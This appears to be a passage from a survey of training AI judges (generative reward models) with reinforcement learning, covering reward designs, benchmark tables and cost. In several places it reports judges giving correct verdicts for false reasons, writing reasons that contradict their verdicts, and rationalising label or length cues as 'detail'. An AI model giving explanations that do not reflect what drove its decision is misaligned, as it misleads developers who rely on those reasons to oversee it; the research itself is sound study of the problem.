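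All these studies rely on a language model to check the reasons, and the result depends on what the model is asked. On 49 hand-labelled critiques in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, GPT-5 mini was right 49% of the time when asked directly whether a critique was sound, and 86% of the time when it compared the critique's main points with those of a human critique. In a different setting, *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had three language models rate explanations of why a request had been denied. When asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and the ratings were barely related to whether the explanations were faithful. Two of the three did far better when asked whether changing the facts named in an explanation would get the request approved.

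### Rewarding the reasons

Researchers have added the quality of the justification to the reward in several ways. RM-NLHF, the method of Wang and colleagues, gives a bonus. GPT-5 mini extracts the main arguments from the judge's critique and the human one, then computes an F1 score, which falls if the judge omits human points or adds others. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output has an invalid format} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda & \text{if the verdict is right and F1 exceeds 0.5} \\ 1 & \text{if the verdict is right and F1 is 0.5 or less} \end{cases}$$

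where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. For pairs without a human critique, the researchers trained a scalar model to predict the reward from the judge's critique. They kept updating it during training because the judge's critiques change and the predictions otherwise become less accurate. Giving the bonus only where human critiques existed worked worse than giving no bonus at all.

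The method in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* multiplies instead of adding. The reward is 0 for a wrong verdict and otherwise equals the average precision of the judge's list of reasons, which is higher when the matching reasons come early. Suppose annotators gave four reasons, and the first and third reasons on the judge's list match two of them. Precision is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so the reward is

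$$\frac{1 + \frac{2}{3}}{4} = 0.42$$

If the matches had come fourth and fifth, the reward would be 0.16.

*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also multiplies the justification score by a score for the verdict, so a wrong verdict reduces the reward to 0, but it changes the form of the justification. The judge first lists the differences between the two responses and marks each as material or immaterial. It then turns the material differences into criteria, applies them to both responses and gives a verdict. A language model matches the listed differences and criteria one to one with reference evidence. If the reference has four items, only the judge's first four claims count, and two full matches give a score of 2/4. This limit removes the incentive to list everything.

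The choice between adding and multiplying affects how training treats a lucky verdict. The table shows the GRPO advantages for the four earlier judgements about colours, with $\lambda = 1$ and each justification counted as either a full match or no match.

| Judgement | Verdict only | Bonus | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spots the yellow, picks A (two of these) | +0.58 | +0.90 | +1.00 |
| Miscounts the colours, picks A | +0.58 | −0.30 | −1.00 |
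| Picks B | −1.73 | −1.51 | −1.00 |

Multiplying gives a correct verdict with a false reason the same reward as a wrong verdict, while the bonus method still distinguishes them. But if none of the four justifications for a difficult pair matched the reference, multiplying would make every reward 0, and the judge would learn nothing from the group. With the bonus method, it would still learn which verdict was right.

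### Effects on accuracy and on trained policies

All the groups compared their judges with versions trained on verdicts alone. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Lai and colleagues' method, R-Align, gives a reward of 1 only if the verdict is right and the justification matches the reference.

| Judge | Test | Verdict only | Reasons rewarded too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, 14B | RM-Bench | 83.6 | 86.7 |
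| Rationale consistency, 14B | JudgeBench | 70.0 | 79.1 |
| Rationale consistency, 30B | RM-Bench | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| Rationale consistency, 30B | JudgeBench | 75.7 | 82.0 |
| RM-NLHF, 7B | Mean of seven tests | 61.6 | 63.4 |
| RightDiff, 8B | RewardBench | 85.4 | 86.1 |
| RightDiff, 8B | RM-Bench | 71.8 | 76.1 |
| R-Align, 14B | RewardBench 2 | 88.1 | 92.0 |
| R-Align, 14B | PPE, human preference | 65.7 | 65.7 |

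(The RM-NLHF paper reports a mean of 64.8 for its full method, but its seven scores average 63.4.) Accuracy rises in every row except the last. Part of the gain probably comes from extra information, since the reference reasons explain why one response is better and a bare label doesn't. In RightDiff and R-Align, much larger models wrote or compiled those references, so the judge also learns from a stronger model.

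The effect on the justifications is larger. In RightDiff, reinforcement learning with verdict-only rewards raised spurious correctness from 11.5% to 21.6%, while the full reward lowered it to 5.1%. In the model that Wang and colleagues trained, rationale consistency started at 0.25, fell to 0.21 with verdict-only rewards and rose to 0.37 with their rewards. With verdict-only rewards, the share of the model's reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. On creative writing, which different annotators had labelled, Wang and colleagues' method raised rationale consistency by only 0.014, so much of what the judge learned may be specific to HelpSteer3.

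Several of the groups also trained policies with their judges. Lai and colleagues report that policies trained with R-Align judges outperformed those trained with standard baselines, with consistent gains in science and mathematics, coding, instruction-following and general tasks. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues trained one policy with their reason-trained judge and another with the verdict-only version, then tested both on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult chat prompts. In creative writing, the first policy scored 69.1% and the second 62.0%. On the other prompts they scored 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals. For RM-NLHF, four language models compared two policies' answers on the same benchmark. The policy trained with the full method won 52.3% of comparisons on average and lost 39.4%, though the margin ranged from 5 to 23 points depending on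 which model compared the answers. It also wrote shorter responses, so length doesn't explain its lead.

The evidence for RightDiff is weaker on this point. Chen and colleagues used it to choose preference pairs for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on such pairs without reinforcement learning. The policy's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 51.3% to 56.4%, compared with 55.1% when a scalar Skywork model chose the pairs. They don't report training a policy on pairs chosen by the verdict-only version, so the gain can't be attributed to RightDiff's better justifications.

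### Structure and length

A longer justification isn't necessarily better if its content matters. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this by training versions of one 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write justifications with different structures. A breadth justification covers many criteria, collected from several independent critiques. In a depth justification, the model first solves the task, then uses its solution to judge the responses on about three criteria. The researchers trained their main model, Mix-GRM, on breadth justifications for matters of preference and depth justifications for questions with a correct answer.

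The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning on 9,000 examples, and then after reinforcement learning that rewarded only the verdict.

| Justification | Preference: fine-tuned | Preference: after RL | Correctness: fine-tuned | Correctness: after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 68.2 | 68.9 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Breadth | 69.3 | 71.0 | 70.2 | 71.5 |
| Depth | 65.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 | 77.7 |
| Mix-GRM | 70.0 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 78.7 |

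After reinforcement learning, depth justifications were 6.2 points more accurate on correctness than breadth justifications. Depth justifications averaged 702 tokens and breadth justifications 824, so length can't explain the difference. A chemistry item in the paper suggests a reason. One response chose an impossible reaction, in which magnesium would have to displace the more reactive potassium. The breadth judge preferred this response because it discussed more of the options, while the depth judge worked out the answer first and rejected the response.

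Zhang and colleagues conclude that breadth suits preference tasks and depth suits correctness tasks. That holds after fine-tuning, but after reinforcement learning the depth judge equals the breadth judge on preference and beats it on correctness. The advantage over unstructured justifications is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't report the justifications' length. Mix-GRM is still the most accurate in every column of the results. It used the structure intended for the task 73% of the time after fine-tuning and 95% after reinforcement learning, although structure was not part of the reward. The accuracy results measure how well a structure leads to the right verdict, not whether the claims in the justification are true.

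### Do the reasons cause the verdict?

Each of the rewards for reasons described above compares the judge's text with a reference and separately checks the final choice, so none depends on what caused the verdict. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasons alone, their judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasoning. A judge can thus learn to write the reasons people would give without using them to decide.

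*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested for hidden causes of verdicts by changing labels. Five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged pairs of summaries, each labeled as the work of a language model or of older extraction software. In most of the experiments, the two summaries were paraphrases with the same content, so neither should have won. When the researchers showed false labels and then corrected them, judges with a plain prompt changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, although the summaries stayed the same.

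With the plain prompt, the models give the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation can't have caused the verdict, and the result is less relevant to reasoning judges. A second prompt told the models to reason about accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding, and they still changed 76% to 82% of their verdicts. With a third, they wrote notes with quotations from the texts, then based their scores on those notes alone, without changing them. They changed 5% to 22% of their verdicts. Some of that stability may come from ties, since the models rated 82% to 94% of equivalent pairs as equal with this prompt when the labels were hidden.

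Tapwal and colleagues also padded one summary with redundant text. This moved 4% to 11% of verdicts towards the padded summary under the plain prompt. With the four criteria, it moved 9% to 14%, and about half to two-thirds of the explanations echoed the cue, for instance by describing extra length as detail. Jayarao and colleagues, by contrast, found that reasoning made a Qwen3 judge less sensitive to length. The models and prompts differ too much to explain why the results differ, but a list of criteria doesn't guarantee that a judge will ignore length.

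Passing such a test is necessary but not sufficient, as Tapwal and colleagues note. A judge could ignore every label and still write reasons that play no part in its decision. Most of the judges studied by Feng and colleagues became less consistent when the explanation was removed, so writing one does affect many verdicts. Editing individual claims would test more directly whether the particular reasons in the text are the ones that matter.

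### Are generative judges more interpretable?

Supporters of generative judges often argue that they are more interpretable than scalar models, and in one respect this is clearly true. A person can check in seconds whether Response B lists only two colours, as a judge might claim, but a score of 3.1 gives them nothing to check. If the judge's reasons are true and important enough to settle the comparison, they support the verdict regardless of how the judge reached it.

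Good critiques also help a model revise its work. In one RM-NLHF experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote programs using only a judge's critiques. With critiques from the full method, 87.2% of the rewritten programs passed the tests, compared with 82.3% with critiques from the verdict-only judge. The same judge had selected the drafts in both cases, so the difference came from the critiques.

A justification helps a developer understand the judge itself only if changing the reasons would change the verdict. A developer who wants to know whether a judge favours long responses can't find out from justifications that describe length as "detail". Nor can the developer predict verdicts on new responses from reasons that had no effect on the old ones. Training on human reasons could make this problem harder to notice, because it makes the text more convincing whether or not the verdict depends on it.

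Developers can limit what the judge receives at each step. When Chen and colleagues prepared RightDiff's training examples, they withheld the responses from the model that wrote the criteria, so it had to work from the list of differences. The trained judge has both responses and writes everything in one pass, and nothing forces its verdict to follow from its criteria. A separate model given only the justification would have to base its verdict on that text, but it would also repeat any error in the text.

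## Does reinforcement learning make a better judge?

Most judges become more accurate after reinforcement learning, and several beat judges that had supervised training on the same data. The gains tend to be largest in mathematics and code and smaller on matters of preference. They also depend on the starting model and its earlier training. If a stronger model can write justifications that follow the same standard as the labels, training a judge to imitate them may achieve most of what reinforcement learning would. In one comparison, however, judges trained with GRPO did worse than ordinary scalar models.

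### One training step

Reinforcement learning gets around the shortage of written justifications because the judge writes its own and needs only the label to grade them.

Take one pair in which response A has the label "better". The judge reads the prompt and both responses and samples eight outputs, each with a justification and a verdict. Suppose five choose A. Those five get a reward of 1 and the other three get 0, so the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. The advantages are

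$$\frac{1-0.625}{0.484} = +0.77 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0-0.625}{0.484} = -1.29$$

GRPO gives each token in an output that output's advantage, but limits how far one step can move the token's probability. With the settings in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), if a token had a probability of 0.50, its contribution to the training objective stops increasing once that probability rises above 0.65 in a correct output or falls below 0.40 in a wrong one.

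If a share $p$ of the outputs is correct, each correct one gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. A single correct verdict out of eight gets +2.65, while seven correct verdicts get +0.38 each. If the judge gets a pair right 90% of the time, all eight samples are correct in 43% of groups. Those groups have no effect, so the training signal weakens as the judge gets more of its data right.

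Some researchers use rewards of +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. As long as these are the only two values, the advantages are identical.

### A bonus that cancels

Verdict rewards don't stop a pairwise judge from favouring a response for its position, so in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) also tried rewarding consistency. They sampled eight judgements with the responses in each order and took a majority vote in each set. If both majorities were correct, they gave every correct judgement an extra reward of 1.

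This bonus has almost no effect. It depends on the two majority votes, which are the same for every judgement in a group, so it raises all the correct rewards in that group from 1 to 2. If $a_i$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the multiplier, the advantage is

$$\frac{c\,a_i - c\,\bar a}{c\,s_a} = \frac{a_i - \bar a}{s_a}$$

where $\bar a$ and $s_a$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $a_i$. In the example, the rewards become five 2s and three 0s, with a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.97. The advantages are still +0.77 and −1.29. Only the small constant that programmers add to the denominator to avoid division by zero keeps the two cases from being exactly equal. Raychev and colleagues point this out themselves and give the bonus no credit for their judges' accuracy.

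A bonus can still have an effect after the normalisation if it differs between correct outputs in the same group, as a bonus for sound justifications does. It also works to reward a correct verdict only if the judge is still correct with the order reversed. Some groups then contain only zeros and drop out of training.

### J1

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a consistency reward of that second type in one version of its judge. The paper is also one of the more thorough tests of reinforcement learning for judges, because it includes a competitor trained on the same data and many variants of the method.

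The training set has 22,000 synthetic pairs of responses, none labelled by people. For 17,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, a language model altered the user's instruction and answered the altered version, and that answer became the rejected response. For 5,000 competition mathematics problems, the rejected responses were solutions with the wrong final answer. Because the researchers knew how they had made each pair, they could tell which verdicts to reward, even on open-ended requests that have no correct answer.

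They trained two main judges, from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, without a supervised stage first. Training used five samples per prompt, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Each pair of responses appeared in both orders in the same batch.

The comparison is with EvalPlanner, an earlier judge that writes a plan for the evaluation and then carries it out. It used the same pairs and Llama models but was trained with two rounds of DPO on justifications collected beforehand, whereas GRPO uses new samples from the judge as it improves. The table gives accuracy in per cent. On JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval, a set of 205 pairs that tests compliance with several constraints at once, an item counts as correct only if the judge is right with the responses in both orders.

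| Judge | PPE, human preference | PPE, correctness | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | FollowBenchEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, untrained | 56.4 | 54.7 | 69.5 | 54.0 | 32.3 | 30.2 |
| EvalPlanner 8B | 55.5 | 53.0 | 83.0 | 68.1 | 30.2 | 45.3 |
| J1 8B | 60.3 | 59.2 | 85.7 | 73.4 | 42.0 | 48.3 |
| Llama 70B, untrained | 65.9 | 65.7 | 85.4 | 69.5 | 48.6 | 52.2 |
| EvalPlanner 70B | 65.6 | 70.2 | 93.8 | 82.1 | 56.6 | 65.4 |
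| J1 70B | 66.3 | 72.9 | 93.3 | 82.7 | 60.0 | 69.3 |

Across both halves of PPE, the 70B J1 judge scores 69.6, EvalPlanner 67.9 and the untrained model 65.8. Nearly all of J1's improvement over the untrained model comes from the correctness half, where it gains 7.2 points. On the human preference half, it gains 0.4 points, within the sampling error of about half a point, and remains 2 points below DeepSeek's scalar model.

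GRPO's advantage over DPO is clear at 8B, where J1 leads on all six tests. At 70B, J1 and EvalPlanner are almost level on RewardBench and RM-Bench. EvalPlanner is 0.5 points ahead on RewardBench, even though Whitehouse and colleagues selected the J1 models by their RewardBench accuracy. J1 leads by 3.4 points on JudgeBench and 3.9 on FollowBenchEval, but these test sets are small and each lead is little more than one standard error.

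The researchers also compared J1 with a Llama model that had learned to reason from 800,000 long outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. At 70B, that model scored 46.0 on JudgeBench and J1 scored 60.0, while Llama without further training scored 48.6. Training the model to reason at length, without training it to judge, therefore didn't make it a reliable judge.

### Consistency in J1

The next table shows how several versions of J1 perform on PPE's correctness items when the order of the two responses is swapped. The first column gives ordinary accuracy averaged over the two orders. The last column gives the share of items on which a pairwise judge changed its verdict after the swap or a pointwise judge gave both responses the same score.

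| Judge | Accuracy, one order | Right in both orders | Flips or ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained, pairwise | 54.4 | 30.2 | 44.1 |
| J1 8B, one random order per pair | 58.0 | 38.3 | 36.7 |
| J1 8B, both orders | 58.8 | 39.1 | 36.8 |
| J1 8B, consistency reward | 58.3 | 43.9 | 28.7 |
| J1 8B, pointwise | – | 53.8 | 9.4 |
| J1 70B, both orders | 72.6 | 61.2 | 21.9 |
| J1 70B, pointwise | – | 65.0 | 13.7 |

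Showing the judge both orders in training made little difference here. The consistency reward cut flips by 8 points and left ordinary accuracy about the same. It was less successful on JudgeBench. The 8B judge trained on both orders was right on 63.1% of items in one order and 51.4% in the other. With the consistency reward, the figures were 52.3% and 64.6%, so the gap stayed at about 12 points but favored the other order.

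The pointwise version of J1 avoids position bias by design because it reads one response at a time and scores it from 0 to 10. It still learns from pairs of responses, which it scores separately, and both outputs receive a reward of 1 if the preferred response has the higher score.

Pointwise J1 is right in both orders far more often than pairwise J1, but this overstates how much better it judges. When a judge has no clear preference, a pairwise verdict may flip with the order of the responses, and the item counts as wrong. Pointwise scores usually still differ a little, so the item counts as right about half the time. With half credit for ties, the 8B pointwise judge scores 58.5, compared with 58.3 for the pairwise judge with the consistency reward. At 70B the figures are 71.9 and 72.6. The two formats are about equally good at finding the correct response on this test, but the pointwise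 judge picks a response more often.

### How much do the details matter?

Whitehouse and colleagues varied one part of the recipe at a time for the 8B pairwise judge. The KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, and an entropy bonus rewards more varied output.

| Version | PPE, preference | PPE, correctness | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | FollowBenchEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
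| Default | 60.3 | 59.2 | 85.7 | 42.0 | 73.4 | 48.3 |
| Negative reward for wrong verdicts | 60.0 | 59.1 | 85.4 | 44.9 | 70.8 | 42.0 |
| Extra reward for format | 60.2 | 58.3 | 85.6 | 40.3 | 71.8 | 49.3 |
| Plan first, then evaluate | 59.1 | 58.9 | 85.8 | 44.3 | 71.8 | 50.2 |
| Scores in place of a verdict | 60.7 | 59.7 | 85.8 | 41.7 | 72.3 | 46.3 |
| Scores and a verdict | 59.7 | 59.3 | 85.1 | 41.4 | 71.5 | 41.0 |
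| No KL penalty | 59.8 | 59.4 | 84.9 | 42.9 | 69.8 | 48.3 |
| Entropy bonus | 59.3 | 58.9 | 84.1 | 39.4 | 71.7 | 42.4 |

The negative reward for wrong verdicts in the second row shouldn't change anything, because when there are only two possible rewards, the advantages are the same whatever the values are. Yet the scores differ from the default by 2.6 points on RM-Bench, 2.9 on JudgeBench and 6.3 on FollowBenchEval. Unless badly formatted outputs received a third value, these differences can only be chance variation between training runs.

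Most of the other differences in the table are no larger than that, so they can't show which version is best. But the method is fairly robust, since no version falls more than 1.6 points below the default on RewardBench or 1.2 on either half of PPE. The planning prompt, modelled on EvalPlanner's, does about as well as the default, so J1's lead over EvalPlanner at 8B probably comes from the training method, not the prompt.

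### Gains over supervised training

Other groups trained judges with GRPO at about the same time, from different starting points. In the table, "distillation" means supervised training on text written by a stronger model.

| Judge | Starting model | Distillation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | Llama Instruct, 8B and 70B | None | 1 or 0 for the verdict |
| JudgeLRM | Qwen2.5 Instruct, 3B and 7B | None | Several parts, including format and closeness to labelled scores |
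| RM-R1 | Qwen2.5 Instruct, 7B to 32B | About 8,700 written judgements | +1 or −1 for the verdict |
| RM-R1, second version | Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 7B to 32B | General reasoning only | +1 or −1 for the verdict |
| Reward Reasoning Model (RRM) | Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 7B and 32B | General reasoning only | +1 or −1 for the verdict |

*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) directly compares reinforcement learning with supervised training, using the same Qwen2.5 models and the same 100,000 examples for both. GPT-4 scored the two answers in each example from 1 to 10, and the judge has to predict both scores.

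Their reward gives the judge 1 point for correct format, then adds 2 points if the right answer gets the higher score or subtracts 1.5 if it doesn't. The judge earns another 1 point for matching both labelled scores exactly, or 0.6 if its combined error across the two scores is within 2. It earns a final 0.2 if the gap between its scores is at least as wide as the labelled gap. If the labels are 8 and 5, an output of 8 and 5 earns 4.2, and an output of 5 and 8 earns −0.5. Outputs of 9 and 5 and of 7 and 5 are equally close to the labels, but the first earns 3.8 and the second 3.6, so the judge earns slightly more for overstating the gap than for understating it.

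On new pairs from the same source, labeled by GPT-4, reinforcement learning barely beat supervised training. The 3B model agreed with the labels 83.7% of the time after reinforcement learning and 83.6% after supervised training, and the 7B model 83.7% and 82.0%. The difference was much larger on PandaLM, a test of about 1,000 pairs with human labels, where the 3B model scored 77.7% against 70.6% and the 7B model 78.3% against 73.6%. One would expect this pattern if supervised training had fitted GPT-4's way of scoring more closely than reinforcement learning did.

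About half of the 7B model's gain on PandaLM depended on the reward's terms for closeness and gap. Without them, agreement fell to 75.8%. Adding a bonus for justifications longer than 120 tokens left agreement unchanged but lowered F1 from 75.1 to 71.3.

But JudgeLRM does poorly on newer benchmarks. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that it averages 64.3% on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, the lowest complete average in the paper's comparison table. RM-R1's 7B judge, also built on Qwen2.5 Instruct, averages 73.9%. The two judges differ in data, prompt and distillation, so the gap has several possible causes. JudgeLRM's low average does show that reinforcement learning on GPT-4's scores isn't enough for good judgement in general.

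*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) also compares two judges trained from the same models on the same data. The data contained about 420,000 pairs, many of which matched a correct answer with an incorrect one to a question that a program could check. RRM learned to reason before giving a verdict, while DirectJudge learned to give a verdict with no reasoning. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench.

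| Category | DirectJudge 7B | RRM 7B | DirectJudge 32B | RRM 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.0 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 94.7 |
| Chat Hard | 69.7 | 70.4 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| Safety | 85.5 | 80.7 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| Reasoning | 79.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 98.3 |
| Mean | 80.2 | 82.2 | 90.4 | 91.2 |

RRM's higher mean comes entirely from the Reasoning category. DirectJudge is slightly ahead over the other three categories at both model sizes. On PandaLM, RRM leads by 2.6 points at 7B and 2.1 at 32B. RRM and DirectJudge differ in both training method and use of reasoning, so comparing them can't isolate what reinforcement learning adds to a judge that already reasons.

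The paper describes how reinforcement learning changed the judge's writing. The share of the 32B model's judgements containing words typical of checking earlier steps, such as "wait", rose from 53% to 63%. The share with words typical of comparing options rose from 85% to 90%, while the share that broke the problem into parts fell from 17% to 8%. The model started out solving problems and learned to spend more of its text comparing two answers. Keyword counts are a crude measure, though, because a judge can write "wait" without checking anything.

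### Should the judge imitate a stronger model first?

Chen and colleagues argue in RM-R1 that reinforcement learning alone doesn't bring out a model's full ability to reason about preferences. They therefore first train the model on about 8,700 examples in which another model, such as OpenAI's o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, explains why the preferred response is better. That other model is told which response is preferred before it writes, so its explanations justify a verdict it was given. They then apply GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, because, they argue, models trained only by imitation fit particular patterns in the examples and generalise less well.

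The RM-R1 prompt also has the judge first classify the request as "chat" or "reasoning". For chat, it writes a weighted list of criteria, explains them and applies them to both responses. For reasoning, it solves the problem itself and then checks the responses against its own solution.

The second version of RM-R1 skips this distillation stage because it starts from DeepSeek's distilled models, which had already learned from DeepSeek-R1. The starting model changes what the judge is good at. At every size, the second version scores 2 to 5 points higher than the first on RM-Bench. Its high RM-Bench scores come mainly from mathematics and code, where the 32B judge reaches 91.8% and 74.1%. On RMB it scores lower than the first, by 11.3 points at 7B, 0.7 at 14B and 3.2 at 32B. At 32B, the two versions' overall averages are almost the same, 81.5% and 81.2%.

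Huang, He and colleagues (2025) follow a similar order in *Think-J*. The judge first learns to write out its thinking from a small curated dataset, and reinforcement learning then improves that thinking. One version trains offline and uses a separate critic model to help build good and bad examples of justifications. The paper reports that Think-J outperformed both generative and classifier-based judges without extra human labels.

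Two experiments from 2026 measured the stages separately and got opposite results. Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge to choose the better of two short stories. The table shows the judge's agreement with their gold evaluator, a larger judge trained on Reddit votes.

| Training of the 4B judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0 |
| STaR | 60.7 |
| Distillation from Qwen3-32B | 64.7 |
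| GRPO | 83.2 |

STaR is supervised training on the model's own justifications, filtered to those that lead to the right answer. STaR added less than a point here, while GRPO added 23 points.

Liu and colleagues found much less need for GRPO. Their judges, also Qwen3 models, scored single responses from 0 to 9, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b supplied both the correct scores and the reasoning to imitate. After distillation, GRPO mainly repaired formatting. The distilled judges produced malformed outputs, such as endlessly repeating text, 5% to 10% of the time, and GRPO cut this to under 1%.

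The teacher probably explains the difference. In the second experiment, the judge imitated the model whose scores it had to predict, so the justifications it learned from contained the standard that defined a correct answer. In the first, it learned from reasoning traces by Qwen3-32B, a general model, while the labels came from a gold evaluator that writes no traces. Those traces could show the small judge how to reason about stories, but not which stories the gold evaluator would prefer. With GRPO, the judge learned those preferences directly from the labels.

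The 18.5-point gap between GRPO and distillation in the story experiment doesn't measure the advantage of reinforcement learning over supervised learning in general. Answer-only judges given supervised training on the gold evaluator's verdicts also improved substantially over untrained models. The GRPO judges were more accurate than the supervised ones at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but the margin varied.

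The reward that Liu and colleagues used may also have steered GRPO towards formatting. For a labelled score $s$ and a predicted score $\hat s$, it is

$$r = \frac{81 - (\hat s - s)^2}{81}$$

and −1 if the output contains no valid score. A prediction that is off by 2 still earns 0.95. Suppose a group of eight has six exact predictions, one that is off by 2 and one malformed output. The exact predictions get an advantage of +0.39, the inexact one +0.31 and the malformed one −2.65. Training then reinforces the inexact prediction almost as strongly as the exact ones. If 5% to 10% of outputs are malformed, between a third and a little over half of all groups of eight contain at least one, and in those groups format dominates the update.

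Distillation still helped in that experiment. Liu and colleagues trained two judges with GRPO alone and compared them with judges trained with both distillation and GRPO. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The 4B judge scored 85.1 with GRPO alone and 85.9 with both stages, while the 8B judge scored 86.0 and 89.3. Policies trained with the two kinds of judge turned out very differently despite these seemingly modest gaps.

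The evidence is mixed on whether the starting model must already be able to reason. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, training succeeded only after a reasoning model replaced the ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama. J1 started from an ordinary Llama of the same size, without distillation, and gained 11.4 points on JudgeBench and 13.2 on RM-Bench. An ordinary model can therefore work as a starting point, though success seems to depend on data and settings that differ between the two papers.

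### The case against rewarding verdicts alone

Feng and colleagues, who developed Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization (BTPO), argue that the usual method, GRPO, discards the structure of preference data by treating a preference label like the answer to a maths problem. In particular, earlier methods give every pair the same weight, so the judge overfits pairs it already gets right and neglects the ones it gets wrong.

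Let $p$ be the probability that a pairwise judge's verdict on a pair is correct. In a large group, the average GRPO update is proportional to the first expression below. Maximising the logarithm of $p$, the standard statistical objective, gives the second.

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} \qquad\qquad \frac{\nabla p}{p}$$

For GRPO, the factor that multiplies $\nabla p$ is 3.3 for both an easy pair ($p = 0.9$) and a hard pair ($p = 0.1$). For the standard objective, it is 1.1 for the easy pair and 10 for the hard pair, about nine times as much. Extra weight on hard pairs isn't always desirable, since a mislabeled pair also looks hard.

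BTPO's gradient, described earlier, restores this kind of weighting for a pointwise judge. Feng and colleagues used four base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to compare BTPO with a scalar model, *GRAM* and two judges trained by GRPO, one pairwise and one pointwise. The table shows accuracy for two of the base models on helpfulness and harmlessness (HH), instruction-following (IF) and mathematics.

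| Judge | Qwen2.5 7B: HH | Qwen2.5 7B: IF | Qwen2.5 7B: maths | Llama 3.1 8B: HH | Llama 3.1 8B: IF | Llama 3.1 8B: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 67.9 | 58.7 | 84.5 | 67.4 | 63.4 | 80.4 |
| GRAM | 68.7 | 50.2 | 81.0 | 67.1 | 50.0 | 71.9 |
| GRPO, pairwise | 64.7 | 52.2 | 53.7 | 65.3 | 53.4 | 50.2 |
| GRPO, pointwise | 59.3 | 50.0 | 52.4 | 58.7 | 50.0 | 58.4 |
| BTPO | 70.4 | 60.1 | 87.6 | 72.2 | 65.2 | 84.2 |

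Another table in the paper lists BTPO's scores with the Qwen model as 61.4 on instruction-following and 85.4 on mathematics. Both GRPO judges scored below the scalar model on every task with all four base models. Feng and colleagues conclude that treating preference modelling as a generation task and applying standard reinforcement learning can harm generalisation.

The weighting of pairs doesn't convincingly explain such low scores in mathematics. The GRPO judges score close to the 50% expected from guessing, in the subject where other groups report the largest gains. In J1's tests, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.9% on PPE's mathematics pairs before any training and 70.0% after GRPO. The two studies used different pairs, but since GRPO raised accuracy in J1, some practical problem probably caused the near-chance scores in the other study.

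Formatting errors are one possible explanation. The judges had no supervised training beforehand, and the researchers raised any accuracy below 50% to 50% because such scores typically came from malformed outputs. BTPO avoids this problem because the judge doesn't have to write out a verdict.

Feng and colleagues considered this explanation and tested the published 7B RM-R1 judge, which had been trained with both distillation and GRPO. It scored 62.7% on helpfulness and harmlessness, 52.2% on instruction-following and 55.0% in mathematics, and further training on their data hardly helped. These results are evidence against formatting being the whole explanation. But their pairwise prompt omits detailed evaluation instructions. If they also used it for RM-R1, the judge did not receive the instruction to solve the problem first, which its method in mathematics relies on.

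The weak results on instruction-following may have little to do with reinforcement learning. GRAM, which uses no reinforcement learning, also scores about 50% there. Like the pairwise GRPO judge, it reads both responses together.

The evidence for BTPO is stronger than the evidence against GRPO. BTPO beat the scalar model on all three tasks with all four base models, by 1.3 to 9.1 points, without justifications from a stronger model. The researchers also tested whether justifications help when the judge isn't trained to write them. They had a Llama model with 3 billion parameters write justifications without such training, then fitted a scalar model to the responses and justifications together. Its accuracy differed from that of a scalar model fitted to the responses alone by −0.1 points on helpfulness and harmlessness, +0.9 on instruction-following and +0.9 in mathematics. All three changes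 are smaller than BTPO's gains with the same Llama model.

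## What does a reasoning judge cost, and can the cost be cut?

A reasoning judge costs more to run than a scalar model because it writes its justification one token at a time, while a scalar model only reads the response. The extra text makes verdicts more accurate, but with diminishing returns. In one experiment, increasing the reasoning from about 40 to 200 tokens improved a judge nearly twice as much as increasing it from 200 to almost 1,000. Developers can often keep most of the gain for about half the cost by sending only some response pairs to the reasoning judge.

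### The cost of one judgement

A language model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes. Suppose a prompt and response together have 1,000 tokens. A scalar model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 trillion operations to score the response. A reasoning judge of the same size that writes another 1,000 tokens needs about twice as many operations.

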